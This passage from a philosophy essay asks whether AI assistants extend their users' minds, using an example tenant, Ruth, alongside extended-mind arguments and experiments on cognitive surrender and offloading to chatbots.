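Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this in three experiments. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind and some thought reveals the right one. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

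Participants could consult an assistant running GPT-4o before typing their own answers. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, 121 of whom had no assistant. The second had 485 people, some in the laboratory and some online, and gave about half of them a 30-second limit per question. The third had 450 people online. Some of them received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right.

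The table covers only the questions on which people consulted the assistant, which was a little over half in the first two experiments.

| Condition | People with the assistant | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 238 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 257 | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 228 | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 212 | 87.6% | 80.0% |
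| Third, reward and feedback | 238 | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. They count a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the assistant and followed a wrong answer, which happened in 73.2 percent of the cases where it was wrong. But a final answer doesn't show how much thought came before it. Some people may have read the assistant's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

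Some people who gave the assistant's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone, since it was the answer that comes to mind most easily. People without an assistant answered only 45.8 percent of the questions correctly. People with the assistant answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. These figures include questions on which they didn't consult it. Assuming the assistant had no effect on those questions, we can divide each change in accuracy by the share of questions on which people consulted it. Where they did, its wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.528), and its right answers raised accuracy by about 46 (25.2/0.544). The harm was large, but much smaller than one might infer from a follow rate of 80 percent.

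People with the assistant were also more confident, rating their overall confidence at 77 percent compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

With reward and feedback, people rejected 42.3 percent of wrong answers, up from 20.0 percent, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Shaw and Nave introduced both at once, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. When Ruth asks about trains, she has something like both, because she wants to arrive on time and soon finds out whether the answer was right. When she asks about her deposit, she has money at stake but may never learn whether the answer was right.

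In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 people used the assistant once or never, so they would fail Clark's requirement of routinely using the resource. Across the experiments, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. The people who best meet Clark's condition of trust are therefore also the most exposed to an assistant's errors.

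Experience in a field reduces this exposure but doesn't remove it. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy was normally about 80 percent but fell to between 20 and 45 percent when they saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. More experienced radiologists resisted the wrong suggestions better, but they were misled too.

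### How many accepted answers are wrong

Ruth's assistant is wrong much less often than the one in these experiments. Let *a* be its accuracy, *r* the share of right answers that she accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then the share of her accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − a)w / [ar + (1 − a)w]

Suppose the assistant is right 90 percent of the time, and Ruth accepts 95 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, she accepts 855 right ones and 80 wrong ones, so about 8.6 percent of the answers she accepts are wrong. The table compares this with other cases, including one that uses the acceptance rates Shaw and Nave found when participants received rewards and feedback.

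| Case | Assistant's accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth accepts everything | 90% | 10.0% |
| Ruth accepts 95% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 90% | 8.6% |
| Ruth accepts 92.2% of right and 57.7% of wrong answers | 90% | 6.5% |
| Ruth accepts 95% of right and 80% of wrong answers | 99% | 0.8% |

In the 8.6 percent case, she rejects 20 wrong answers but also 45 right ones. Improving the assistant's accuracy helps far more than improving her alertness.

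These figures may understate how often she would accept a wrong answer, because they come from people who met one about half the time. Someone who meets one only one time in ten may be less alert. In a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, cited by Margondai and colleagues, recruiters with a better AI system examined résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

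### Monitoring one's own memory

Even memory may not meet the standard of automatic endorsement. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that people do not automatically accept what they retrieve. Processes that psychologists call metamemory help determine whether they accept or reject it. One estimates where a recollection came from, using signs such as its level of detail. Another treats fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind, as a sign that it is true. Inga, for example, may recall a street name, feel unsure of it, and decide that she is thinking of another museum.

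Michaelian finds that only one of the four features of Otto's notebook, constant access, fits what psychologists know about memory. People store information they never believed, and at any moment they can't reach much of what they have stored. Michaelian therefore loosens the other three features. In the looser version, people decide whether to accept what they retrieve rather than endorsing it automatically, and they trust at least some of it. Otto's notebook still meets the conditions, and so would Ruth's assistant if she rejected some of its answers.

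The reply has a limit, because "checking" can mean two things. Ruth might read an answer and notice that it seems wrong, much as Inga does with the street name. Or she might compare the answer with the government's page on deposits. Inga doesn't need a second source to monitor her memory in the ordinary way. If Ruth looks up every answer before she acts, the page guides her more than the assistant does.

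It is also harder to notice that an answer may be wrong when it comes from an assistant. Inga tends to recall true things more easily than false ones, so when she hesitates, she has some reason to doubt her answer. Ruth can monitor her assistant as she monitors her memory, but the fluency of its answers is a much weaker sign of whether they are true, and their wording doesn't show whether a statement came from a web page or from the model's parameters.

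Michaelian rejects the stronger conclusion that a notebook is a kind of memory. Biological memory reconstructs the past and helps people imagine possible futures, whereas a notebook preserves entries unchanged. Michaelian allows that a notebook might be part of the mind in some other role, and that an outside store might one day spread its information across a network as the brain does. A language model comes closer to this, since it composes answers from information distributed over its parameters, but that doesn't make its answers easier to monitor.

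### Dotto and Doubting Dan

Someone can also remember correctly without trusting the memory. In a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Aizawa imagines a man called Dotto. When Dotto sees someone's face, the right name always comes to mind, but he never trusts or relies on it. If memory required automatic endorsement, Dotto would have no memory for names, which seems false.

Aizawa adds a second case in the discussion below the post. Dan and Doubting Dan both memorize lists of nonsense syllables and perform identically when tested, but Doubting Dan is convinced he is getting everything wrong. A psychologist would say the two men have the same memory, and Aizawa concludes that trust is irrelevant to whether someone has a memory.

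The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf replies that Dotto does remember the names but doesn't believe them. People remember many things they don't believe, and endorsement turns a retrieved item into a belief. This seems right. If Dotto sees a woman, thinks of the name "Betty", and refuses to call her that, it would be strange to say he believes she is Betty.

Chalmers, who also takes part in the discussion, denies that he and Clark meant the four features as necessary conditions. He says the features make Otto's case clear, and that a case lacking too many of them probably isn't a belief. When another participant equates endorsing something with believing it, Aizawa objects that this makes the endorsement condition trivial, because it then requires only that Otto automatically believe what he retrieves. Chalmers replies that by "endorse" he and Clark more or less meant believing something at that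 moment, and that an account of standing belief can properly mention momentary belief. His reply removes the circularity, but it also means that endorsement adds less to the account than the word suggests.

For Ruth, the result depends on whether the assistant is supposed to hold her beliefs or to take part in her thinking. If she would doubt its answer about repainting, she can hardly have believed that answer before she asked. But if she rejects half of its proposals for her budget, that doesn't by itself show that the exchange is outside her thinking, because someone who works out a budget alone also rejects figures as part of thinking it through. Margondai and colleagues' first premise is therefore plausible for standing beliefs but too strict for thought processes.

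### Checking without being aware of it

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, tries to keep automatic acceptance for beliefs as well. He states the dilemma in terms of knowledge. The more carefully Otto examines his notebook, the more it looks like outside equipment, but if he never examines it, he seems not to deserve credit for being right. Pritchard had described Otto as realizing that his memory is failing and sensibly deciding to use a notebook, which makes him look responsible and so a better candidate for knowledge. Clark says that he and Chalmers deliberately left this reflection out of the example, because people do not usually treat their own memory as an object to examine.

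Clark's solution is that the brain can do the checking without the person's awareness. He relies on predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, the brain also estimates how reliable each source of information is in the present context. In fog, for example, it gives less weight to vision.

Clark illustrates the solution by adapting one of Pritchard's examples. In the original, a man called Temp learns the temperature from a broken thermometer, but a hidden helper adjusts the room to match whatever it shows. In Clark's version, the helper takes Wednesdays off. His character, Temp2, sees the word "Wednesday" on her computer each week, and her brain gradually associates it with bad readings. She stops attending to the thermometer on that day without noticing that she distrusts it. If the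 helper took Tuesdays off instead, her habit would slowly change. Clark thinks that Otto's brain could assess his notebook in the same way, so that Otto could accept its entries without thinking and still have some protection from error.

For this, Temp2 needs some sign of when the thermometer is unreliable and some experience of what happens when it fails. Ruth has neither with the deposit, but she might have both with trains. If her assistant often gets Sunday times wrong, she may start glancing at the station's board on Sundays without ever having decided to.

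Shaw and Nave's experiments do not test this kind of learning fairly. They chose at random which answers would be wrong, so no cue such as the day of the week signalled an error, and people could judge only by the answer itself. Still, people were no less confident after wrong answers, which suggests that unconscious monitoring offers little protection when errors follow no pattern that people can learn.

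Clark allows for conscious checking. If a calculator shows a total far from a person's rough estimate, the person can wonder whether they pressed the wrong key. He also expects people to take conscious care when they first use most new tools. In his view, such care works against extension only while it lasts. He leaves open how designers and users can be cautious about a new technology while still aiming for fluent use.

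### AI extenders and tools that stay noticeable

Another response is to drop the requirement that users endorse answers automatically. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) place AI tools that people use as part of their own thinking on a continuum. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe such extenders as tightly coupled to the user. Margondai and colleagues prefer this approach to the trust-and-glue conditions because it doesn't require automatic endorsement. They propose distinguishing constitutive extension, as in Otto's case, from adaptive extension, in which users should match their trust to the system's reliability.

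If we drop the requirement, we have to explain why the result still counts as extension. A sensible patient also matches trust to reliability when listening to a doctor, and the doctor adapts to the patient, but we don't think the doctor is part of the patient's mind. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, report an answer from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. An extender does not act autonomously, so a person and an extender form one extended agent instead of two agents who collaborate. This excludes the doctor and fits an assistant that helps Ruth with her budget, but it fits less well once she tells the assistant to negotiate with her landlord by email while she does something else.

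Telakivi and colleagues describe a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and doesn't question its instructions as long as everything seems to go well. Without the app, she could hardly find her way. Her trust is automatic but conditional, much like most people's trust in memory. In another example, Jari buys a device that improves his memory. It begins to produce vivid images of events that never happened, and he bases moral decisions on them.

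Accuracy can't be the reason to count the driver's app as part of her mind but treat Jari's device as outside interference, because then Twin Otto's false entry could not be his belief. Telakivi and colleagues avoid this problem by separating what a person's thinking consists of from whether the person is in control as an agent. A device could then be part of Jari's thinking and still undermine his ability to make responsible decisions.

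Designers could keep the conditions for extension and accept that some tools should not meet them. Many philosophers and designers admire tools that become "transparent", meaning that a skilled user stops noticing them, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. In *The Reappearing Tool*, Wheeler (2019) argues that AI-based tools raise problems about knowledge that should make us reconsider aiming for transparency in some cases. Telakivi and colleagues report that he would step back from extended to embedded cognition in certain risky cases. For Ruth, this would mean an assistant that she sometimes notices as a separate thing, even if it then only supports her thinking from outside.

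Smart, Andrada and Clowes argue in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind* that a resource doesn't have to be transparent to be part of the mind. If they are right, Ruth's attention to the assistant would not exclude it. But Clark's requirement of automatic acceptance would remain, because noticing a tool is different from doubting its answer. She could be very aware of a new phone in her hand and still believe whatever she reads on it. She could also use a familiar app without thinking about it, and question an answer only when she sees a notice that the rule on deposits changed last month.

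A warning under every answer would do little good, because it would not separate the doubtful answers from the rest. If only the doubtful answers had warnings, Ruth could accept the others automatically. But the system would have to identify the doubtful answers, and a model's confidence is an imperfect guide to which ones they are.

### Trust limited to tested tasks

Ruth could also check the assistant carefully on one kind of question and, once it has done well, accept its answers on that subject without checking them. She would check first and accept automatically later, so the two demands would not conflict. The taxi driver may have come to trust her app in this way. This also fits Clark's view that conscious care belongs mainly in a person's early use of a tool.

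Train times suit this approach well because feedback comes quickly. An assistant that is wrong 1 percent of the time would pass 300 independent checks in a row only about one time in 20, so 300 correct answers in a row would be good evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. If she asks two such questions each working day, she will have this evidence after about seven months, but she will not have enough disputes about a deposit to test the assistant's answers about them in the same way.

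Ruth also has to recognize when a question falls outside the subject she has tested. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants an AI system. On tasks that suited the system, the consultants completed 12.2 percent more work and were 25.1 percent faster. On a task just beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than consultants without it. Ruth could make the same mistake in a single conversation. She asks which train will get her to work by nine, then whether her off-peak ticket is valid on it. She has never tested the assistant on fare rules, but the second question may feel like part of the same subject.

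If Ruth repeated her tests after an update, she would be checking the assistant but not her own alertness. Clark describes an airport scanner that occasionally shows its operator a false image of a suspicious object, which keeps the operator attentive and lets supervisors measure that attentiveness. Margondai and colleagues similarly advise organizations to plant known errors and count how many their staff catch. An assistant could do the same for Ruth if it corrected each planted error before she acted on it, though few people would want to be given false train times.

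Within these limits, trusting the assistant on tested tasks satisfies both demands. Ruth has good grounds for accepting its train times, accepts them as readily as her own memories, and will soon notice if they start to go wrong. Margondai and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't hold for this use, because she can use the assistant well without checking each answer. But a simple timetable app could do the same job. A conversational assistant offers her much more than such an app on fare rules and deposits, yet on those topics she still has to consult it as she would a well-informed stranger.

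## Answers the user has never accepted before

Ruth's assistant composes most of its answers when she asks, so she can't have accepted them beforehand, except for facts she saved earlier. Otto wrote each entry in his notebook because he had consciously accepted it. Past endorsement, the fourth feature of his case, is therefore the one an assistant most clearly lacks.

### What past endorsement excludes

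Clark and Chalmers listed past endorsement because it was true of Otto, but they doubted that belief requires it, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them. For example, Inga might believe that a shop on her street closes on Mondays without ever thinking about the sign in its window. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) takes their argument to be that it would be arbitrary to require conscious acceptance for beliefs outside the head but not for those inside it.

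Rupert also shows what happens without the requirement. Otto can phone directory assistance, whose operators look up numbers. The service is easy to reach, he calls it whenever he needs a number, and he believes whatever the operator tells him. If the other three features were enough, he would already have a true belief about the phone number of everyone listed. Rupert calls this absurd. Most of us would say only that Otto can find out the numbers.

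Requiring past endorsement removes these beliefs, but Rupert argues that it also undermines the thesis. Conscious acceptance happens inside the organism. If nothing outside the organism can count as a belief until the organism approves it, the organism has a special status, and it seems more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook as a tool. This second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Rupert grants that the thesis requires only that some parts of a mental state lie outside the organism, which is compatible with a special role for consciousness. Inga's stored memories also depend on conscious thought for their approval and use, but only a view as strict as Gertler's excludes them from her mind for that reason.

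Rupert considers two substitutes for past endorsement. Clark once suggested that the resource must be personally tailored to its user, but a king who ordered his subjects to compile a telephone directory for him would still not believe all the numbers in it. The philosopher William Lycan suggested that the person must have caused the entries to exist. Rupert replies that one keystroke can create an enormous database whose contents the person has never seen. Ruth's assistant could meet both conditions without her knowing what an answer will say, since it may tailor the answer to her saved preferences, and her question causes the answer to exist.

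### Laura's encyclopedia and Lone's document

Ludwig (2014), in *Extended cognition and the explosion of knowledge*, argues that defenders of extended cognition cannot consistently require past endorsement. Suppose Otto replaces his notebook with a phone and finds addresses through Google. He once accepted the museum's address, but that isn't why Google has it. If the address must be stored because he endorsed it, he lost his belief by switching to a faster method.

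Ludwig's main example is Laura, who habitually looks up facts in Wikipedia and also edits it. She has updated the population of Tijuana but not Guadalajara, and she no longer remembers which articles she changed. If belief requires past endorsement, she believes the Tijuana figure but not the Guadalajara one, although she finds and uses both in the same way. Ludwig objects that Clark and Chalmers based their argument on what an outside resource does now, not on its history.

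Clark and Chalmers allow in a footnote that history may help determine whether something is a belief, as long as present features matter most. Ludwig considers a compromise of this sort and replies that a distinction between the Tijuana and Guadalajara cases would be useless to cognitive scientists, because it matches no difference in behavior or experience. The reply is convincing in Laura's case because she has forgotten her edits. If she remembered checking the Tijuana figure against a census, she would have a reason to trust it more, and her history would make a difference now.

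If belief doesn't require past endorsement, Laura has millions of beliefs about birth dates, populations and coordinates. Ludwig thinks this may be less absurd than it sounds, partly because the beliefs would cover only simple facts. Smart had objected that finding a fact on a web page takes too much effort. Ludwig agrees when the fact is that Charles Darwin became secretary of the Geological Society in 1838, which Laura would have to search the article for. He disagrees when it is Darwin's birth in 1809, which is in the article's first sentence. He adds that access to the article would not mean Laura understands Darwin's scientific work, because in-depth information takes too long to retrieve.

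An assistant largely removes these limits. Ruth can ask about the 1838 appointment and read one sentence, and she can get a clear summary of natural selection almost as quickly. If slow retrieval was the only reason explanations didn't count as Laura's beliefs, they would count as Ruth's. But Ruth might still be unable to apply the explanation to a new case without asking again, and that is a better reason than retrieval time to deny that she understands it.

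In *All the (Many, Many) Things We Know*, Pedersen and Bjerring argue that extended cognition greatly increases the number of beliefs a person has, even if past endorsement is necessary for belief. In their example, Lone spends a month copying information from reliable websites into a searchable document, consciously accepting each item. The document then has all four features of Otto's notebook. They combine this with reliabilism, the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process forms or sustains it. It follows that Lone knows every true item in the document, and that ten minutes of copying is enough for her to know all the world's capitals.

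The example is less convincing for the first 10,000 prime numbers, which the document also contains. Lone can paste the list in seconds, but considering each number for five seconds would take her almost 14 hours. If she just trusts the website, she has accepted the source but not each entry. If past endorsement is strictly required, a person's extended beliefs are limited to what she has had time to consider. An assistant can produce text much faster than Ruth can consider it, so she could not meet the requirement by having it fill a document for her.

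### Readiness to believe

*Extended knowledge overextended?*, a later paper by Pedersen and Bjerring, examines two attempts to stop this growth of belief. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss asks whether someone who downloads everything about Iceland's fishing industry really believes that the country's exports of marine products were worth 252 billion krónur in 2011. She requires beliefs to respond to evidence and to interact directly with a person's other beliefs and desires. A pupil who thinks all birds can fly automatically drops that belief on learning that ostriches can't, whereas an entry in a notebook would stay there until someone corrected it.

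Pedersen and Bjerring reply by imagining a brain implant that revises its stored entries whenever its owner learns something relevant. They conclude that Wikforss's requirement excludes today's devices but does not rule out runaway belief in principle. An assistant falls between the notebook and the implant. If Ruth mentions that ostriches can't fly and then asks whether all birds can, the model can take her remark into account, but not something she read in a newspaper and never mentioned.

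Carter and Kallestrup make the second attempt by distinguishing preserving beliefs from generating them. Past endorsement is highly relevant to a notebook, which preserves what its owner accepted, but it may not apply to a device that generates new beliefs, such as the one in TrueTemp's head. Pedersen and Bjerring doubt that this approach prevents runaway belief either. But the distinction suggests a better answer, because a device that generates beliefs does so only when it operates. TrueTemp has no belief today about next Tuesday's temperature, even though he will believe whatever reading his device gives that day.

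Being ready to believe something is different from already believing it. A woman who has never multiplied 23 by 17 will believe that the answer is 391 as soon as she works it out, but she doesn't believe it yet. Ruth's readiness to accept what her assistant will say about her deposit seems similar. The assistant can therefore help her form a new belief, but that doesn't mean she held it all along.

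A defender of runaway belief could object that Otto, too, is only ready to believe the address until he opens his notebook. But his notebook already contains the address. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, points out that a language model's outputs are recombined in response to a prompt rather than simply retrieved from stored data. Crediting Ruth with belief in such an answer before she asks would mean that she believes a sentence nobody has written yet, whose content may depend on how she words her question. This reply does not cover Otto's directory or Laura's encyclopedia, where the information already exists. It also helps little with a fact such as the museum's address, if the model gives it however Ruth asks. In those cases, defenders of the thesis still have to require past endorsement or accept the surprising beliefs.

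### One letter, three descriptions

Suppose Ruth's landlord wants to charge her for repainting, and she uses her assistant to help draft a letter arguing that she should not pay. She writes that the walls were already scuffed when she moved in. The assistant inserts her move-in date, which she saved last year, and proposes separating damage she caused from the ordinary aging of the paint. Ruth likes the distinction but notices it counts against her in the kitchen, where she put up shelves. She concedes the kitchen and limits her argument to the bedroom. The assistant then adds that the landlord must allow for the paint's age when calculating any charge.

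In this exchange, Ruth could be retrieving one of her stored beliefs, sharing a thinking process with the assistant, or learning by what philosophers call testimony, that is, from what others say or write. Different evidence would support each description.

| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Best example in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a belief store | The information was there before she asked, and changing it would change what she does. | The information is new to her, or it varies with her wording. | Her move-in date |
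| Shared thinking process | Each step depends on the one before, and both contributions shape the result. | She gives one instruction and accepts a finished text. | The division between damage and aging, and her concession about the kitchen |
| Testimony from a source | She would defend the claim by citing the source, and drop it if the source proved unreliable. | She has her own grounds for the claim. | The rule about the paint's age |

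Clark and Chalmers support the process description when they mention people brainstorming around a table and a philosopher who thinks best by writing. They say that in both cases language couples a thinker to something outside, and the resulting system does what one person could do alone only with much more difficulty. Researchers could test how much the exchange contributes by comparing tenants in Ruth's position who drafted the argument with the assistant to others who only read the finished transcript. If both groups defended the argument equally well, taking part would have mattered little. A large difference in favor of those who took part would show that the exchange contributed substantially, but Rupert could still call it thinking with an outside aid.

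Ruth's belief in the rule about the paint fits the model of testimony because she has only the assistant's word for it. In *Collective and extended knowledge*, Faulkner (2022) discusses the idea that what one person knows can depend on what a group knows. Ruth might know the rule this way if the assistant correctly passed on what housing lawyers know. But a lawyer who told her the rule would also be vouching for it, and it is doubtful that an assistant can vouch for it.

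In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model is not an autonomous agent because it does not produce or maintain itself, generates no goals of its own, and is at most partly the source of its interactions with the world. They call it a "library-that-talks". If they are right, relying on the assistant for the rule is more like reading an unsigned, undated page than taking a lawyer's word.

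### Midtended cognition

In the letter, Ruth and the assistant take turns, so she can usually tell who proposed what. It is harder to tell when a system completes her sentences as she types. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) introduces the subject with a conference speaker who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too … and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker, who already held the opinion and lacked only the word for it, gratefully finishes the sentence.

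When an AI system makes this kind of contribution, they call the result generative midtended cognition, a name that places it between intention, which comes from within a person, and extension into outside materials. They define it as occurring when a system's contributions become a constitutive part of a person's intentional production of something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. It involves two loops. In one, the person writes, reads the result and adjusts it. In the other, the system adds its output to the text and generates the next piece from the whole. The loops must also interact, which means the person has to adopt what the system generates as part of their own activity.

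Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that existing theories of extended cognition don't cover work with generative AI, because those theories assume that only the person contributes anything purposeful. A potter's clay resists and yields without any purpose of its own, whereas generative AI is more like clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's hands. They consider this closer to social cognition than to classical extended cognition, and note that jazz musicians combine their contributions at a similar scale when they improvise together. But they don't count work with an AI system as truly social because, like Barandiaran and Almendros, they deny that the system is an autonomous agent.

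They describe such cases along two dimensions. Width is the amount of context the system responds to, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is the scale at which the person's and the system's contributions combine, from whole works through sentences and single words down to bodily movements and brain activity. Exchanges of whole texts or paragraphs count as conversation, and midtended cognition begins at a finer scale. Ruth's letter is therefore mostly conversation, but it would become midtended if her word processor suggested the next few words mid-sentence. She would then only partly steer the process, because she could accept or reject each suggestion but not choose which ones appeared.

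Requiring that the user feel like the author of an opinion is not enough to show that she already held it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo allow that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they would have written, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. They imagine a diner who hesitates over a wine list while wearing AI glasses. The glasses whisper the name of a white wine whose maker has paid for the promotion. The diner might have chosen that wine anyway, but might just as easily have chosen either of two others on the list. In each case, the choice could feel like the diner's own.

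A more informative question is which other suggestions the person would have refused. The conference speaker would have refused "shallow", because it doesn't express the opinion the speaker already held. Ruth knows so little about deposit law that she might have accepted several different rules about old paint. If her word processor completed that sentence in her usual style, she might feel that she had written it, but she would still have only just been told the rule.

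### Trusted partners and other people

AI assistants can also be compared with the people in Clark and Chalmers's remarks on socially extended cognition, because people, unlike notebooks, can produce answers that nobody has accepted before. They suggest that a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, as well as the spouse and the waiter, might hold some of a person's beliefs, and they do not mention past endorsement here.

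The omission matters more for some of these people than for others. A waiter who remembers a customer's favorite dishes holds information the customer already had, but an accountant may hold figures the client has never seen. Saying that the client already believes those figures is much less natural, and the client would probably say "I don't know, ask my accountant." By the standard Clark and Chalmers apply to the Filofax, that reply counts against extended belief.

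The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked Calvisius Sabinus, a rich man who bought slaves who had memorized the Greek poets. Sabinus supposed that he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. The title of Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* suggests some sympathy for him. But few people would say that Sabinus believed or knew each line before he heard it, even though he had the poems available on demand and no doubt trusted the recitations. Ruth is in much the same position with an answer she has never seen.

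Her assistant is more like a partner than a notebook because it can respond to a new problem, object to a weak point and try again when she rejects a proposal. It is less like a partner in how it holds beliefs. Nell Wooden already knew the names of the people in the hotel lobby when her husband needed them, so he could share what was in her memory. When an assistant composes a new argument, it may have nothing comparable for the user to share until it answers.

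People also have different reasons to trust a partner than to trust an AI assistant. When a couple share a home, a wrong answer would usually lose them both the deposit, so each has a reason to get it right. Noller cites the philosopher Haraldsen's argument that many digital systems serve company interests that can diverge from those of their users. An accountant also has separate interests, but the client can ask who checked the figures and hold that person responsible.

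Of the examples Clark and Chalmers list, the collaborator is the closest to the assistant's role in Ruth's letter. People who work out an argument together don't need to have accepted its steps beforehand, and by the end each can usually explain why the conclusion follows. If Ruth can explain why she gave up the kitchen but not the bedroom, that reasoning is hers, even though the assistant first proposed the distinction. She still needs to look up the rule about old paint before she sends the letter.

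## Experiments on cognitive offloading

Ruth could have written to her landlord without her assistant, but it would have taken her longer and she might not have thought to separate damage from aging. Psychologists call this kind of help cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or physical action to reduce the mental work a task demands. Examples include writing a shopping list and turning a Tetris shape on the screen to see whether it fits. Experiments examine when people offload work and what they can still do after the tool is taken away.

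### Choosing between memory and a reminder

Gilbert and colleagues devised a computer game that shows whether people offload more than they should. In the version Ngai and Gilbert (2026) used in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, a player drags numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box. Some circles appear for two seconds in a color that means they belong on a different side. The player can remember that circle 7 belongs on the left, or immediately drag it next to the left side so that its position serves as a reminder. Each of these circles earns 10 points if the player relied on memory and fewer if they used reminders.

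The game also forces players to use each method in some rounds, which shows how accurate they are with both. A player should be indifferent between the two methods when a circle placed with a reminder earns

v = 10 · m/r

In one memory game, players earn ten points for each correct answer from memory and fewer for each correct answer with reminders. Someone who gets 60 percent right from memory and 100 percent with reminders should be indifferent between the two when a correct answer with reminders earns six points. If it earns only five, using memory earns more on average, and a player who still chooses reminders is offloading too much. Ngai and Gilbert report that studies using this game consistently find a bias toward reminders.

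One cause is low confidence, since people who trust their memory less set more reminders even when their memory is just as good. In an earlier experiment, easy practice rounds or positive feedback made players more confident, and they then set fewer reminders although their memory had not improved. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* (Boldt and Gilbert, 2019) found the same link when people had to think of using reminders themselves. Another cause is that people prefer to avoid the effort of remembering. But their choices are often sensible. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people learned word pairs and saved some on a computer. They mostly saved the hardest pairs, which improved their scores when they could look them up.

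Feedback can improve these choices. Ngai and Gilbert asked players to predict their memory scores in five practice rounds and then told them how they had done. In an experiment with 164 people, those who received this training judged their memory more accurately and came closer to the best use of reminders. A second experiment, with 416 people, confirmed this and found that making predictions without feedback did not help. Ruth gets no such feedback, because if she asks her assistant for her sister's birthday when she doubts her memory, she never finds out whether she would have remembered it.

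### Search engines and memory

The best-known early study of offloading to the internet is a 2011 paper by Sparrow and colleagues. They found that people remembered less of the information itself, but more about where to find it, when they expected to have access to it later. They also argued that hard questions make people think of computers. Their evidence was that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the print color of computer-related words, as if the words' meaning distracted them.

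A replication study, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop effect*, did not conclusively reproduce the second finding. The first finding has more support, though much of it comes from experiments on saving information rather than on search engines. *The cost of saving* reports that taking photos and screenshots impairs memory, and *Digital amnesia* found that people remembered artworks much less well if they took screenshots of them than if they only looked. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a 2026 review by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, attributes such losses partly to people making less effort to learn what they can look up later.

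Otto loses little by not memorizing an address that he can always find in his notebook, as long as he remembers to look there. An AI assistant can take over more of the work than a notebook, because it also reads and combines what it finds. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people learned about a topic using either Google or an AI assistant, then advised a friend without using any technology. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less, and raters found their advice less helpful.

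### Trials that take the assistant away

The most informative experiments randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant and later test everyone without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports one such experiment, in which nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group used an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, another used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. During practice, the chatbot raised grades by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. On the later test without AI, the chatbot group did worse than the group that had practiced without it, but the tutor group did not.

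*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter trials with American adults. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

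In this trial, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were weak at fractions. Liu and colleagues corrected this in a second trial by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand, and the effect was less than half as large. They also found a loss in a third trial, which used reading comprehension questions.

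*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, most with at least seven years of experience. All had to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library they had never used before, and half had an assistant running GPT-4o. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, and it did worse on a quiz about the library, which everyone took without AI. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

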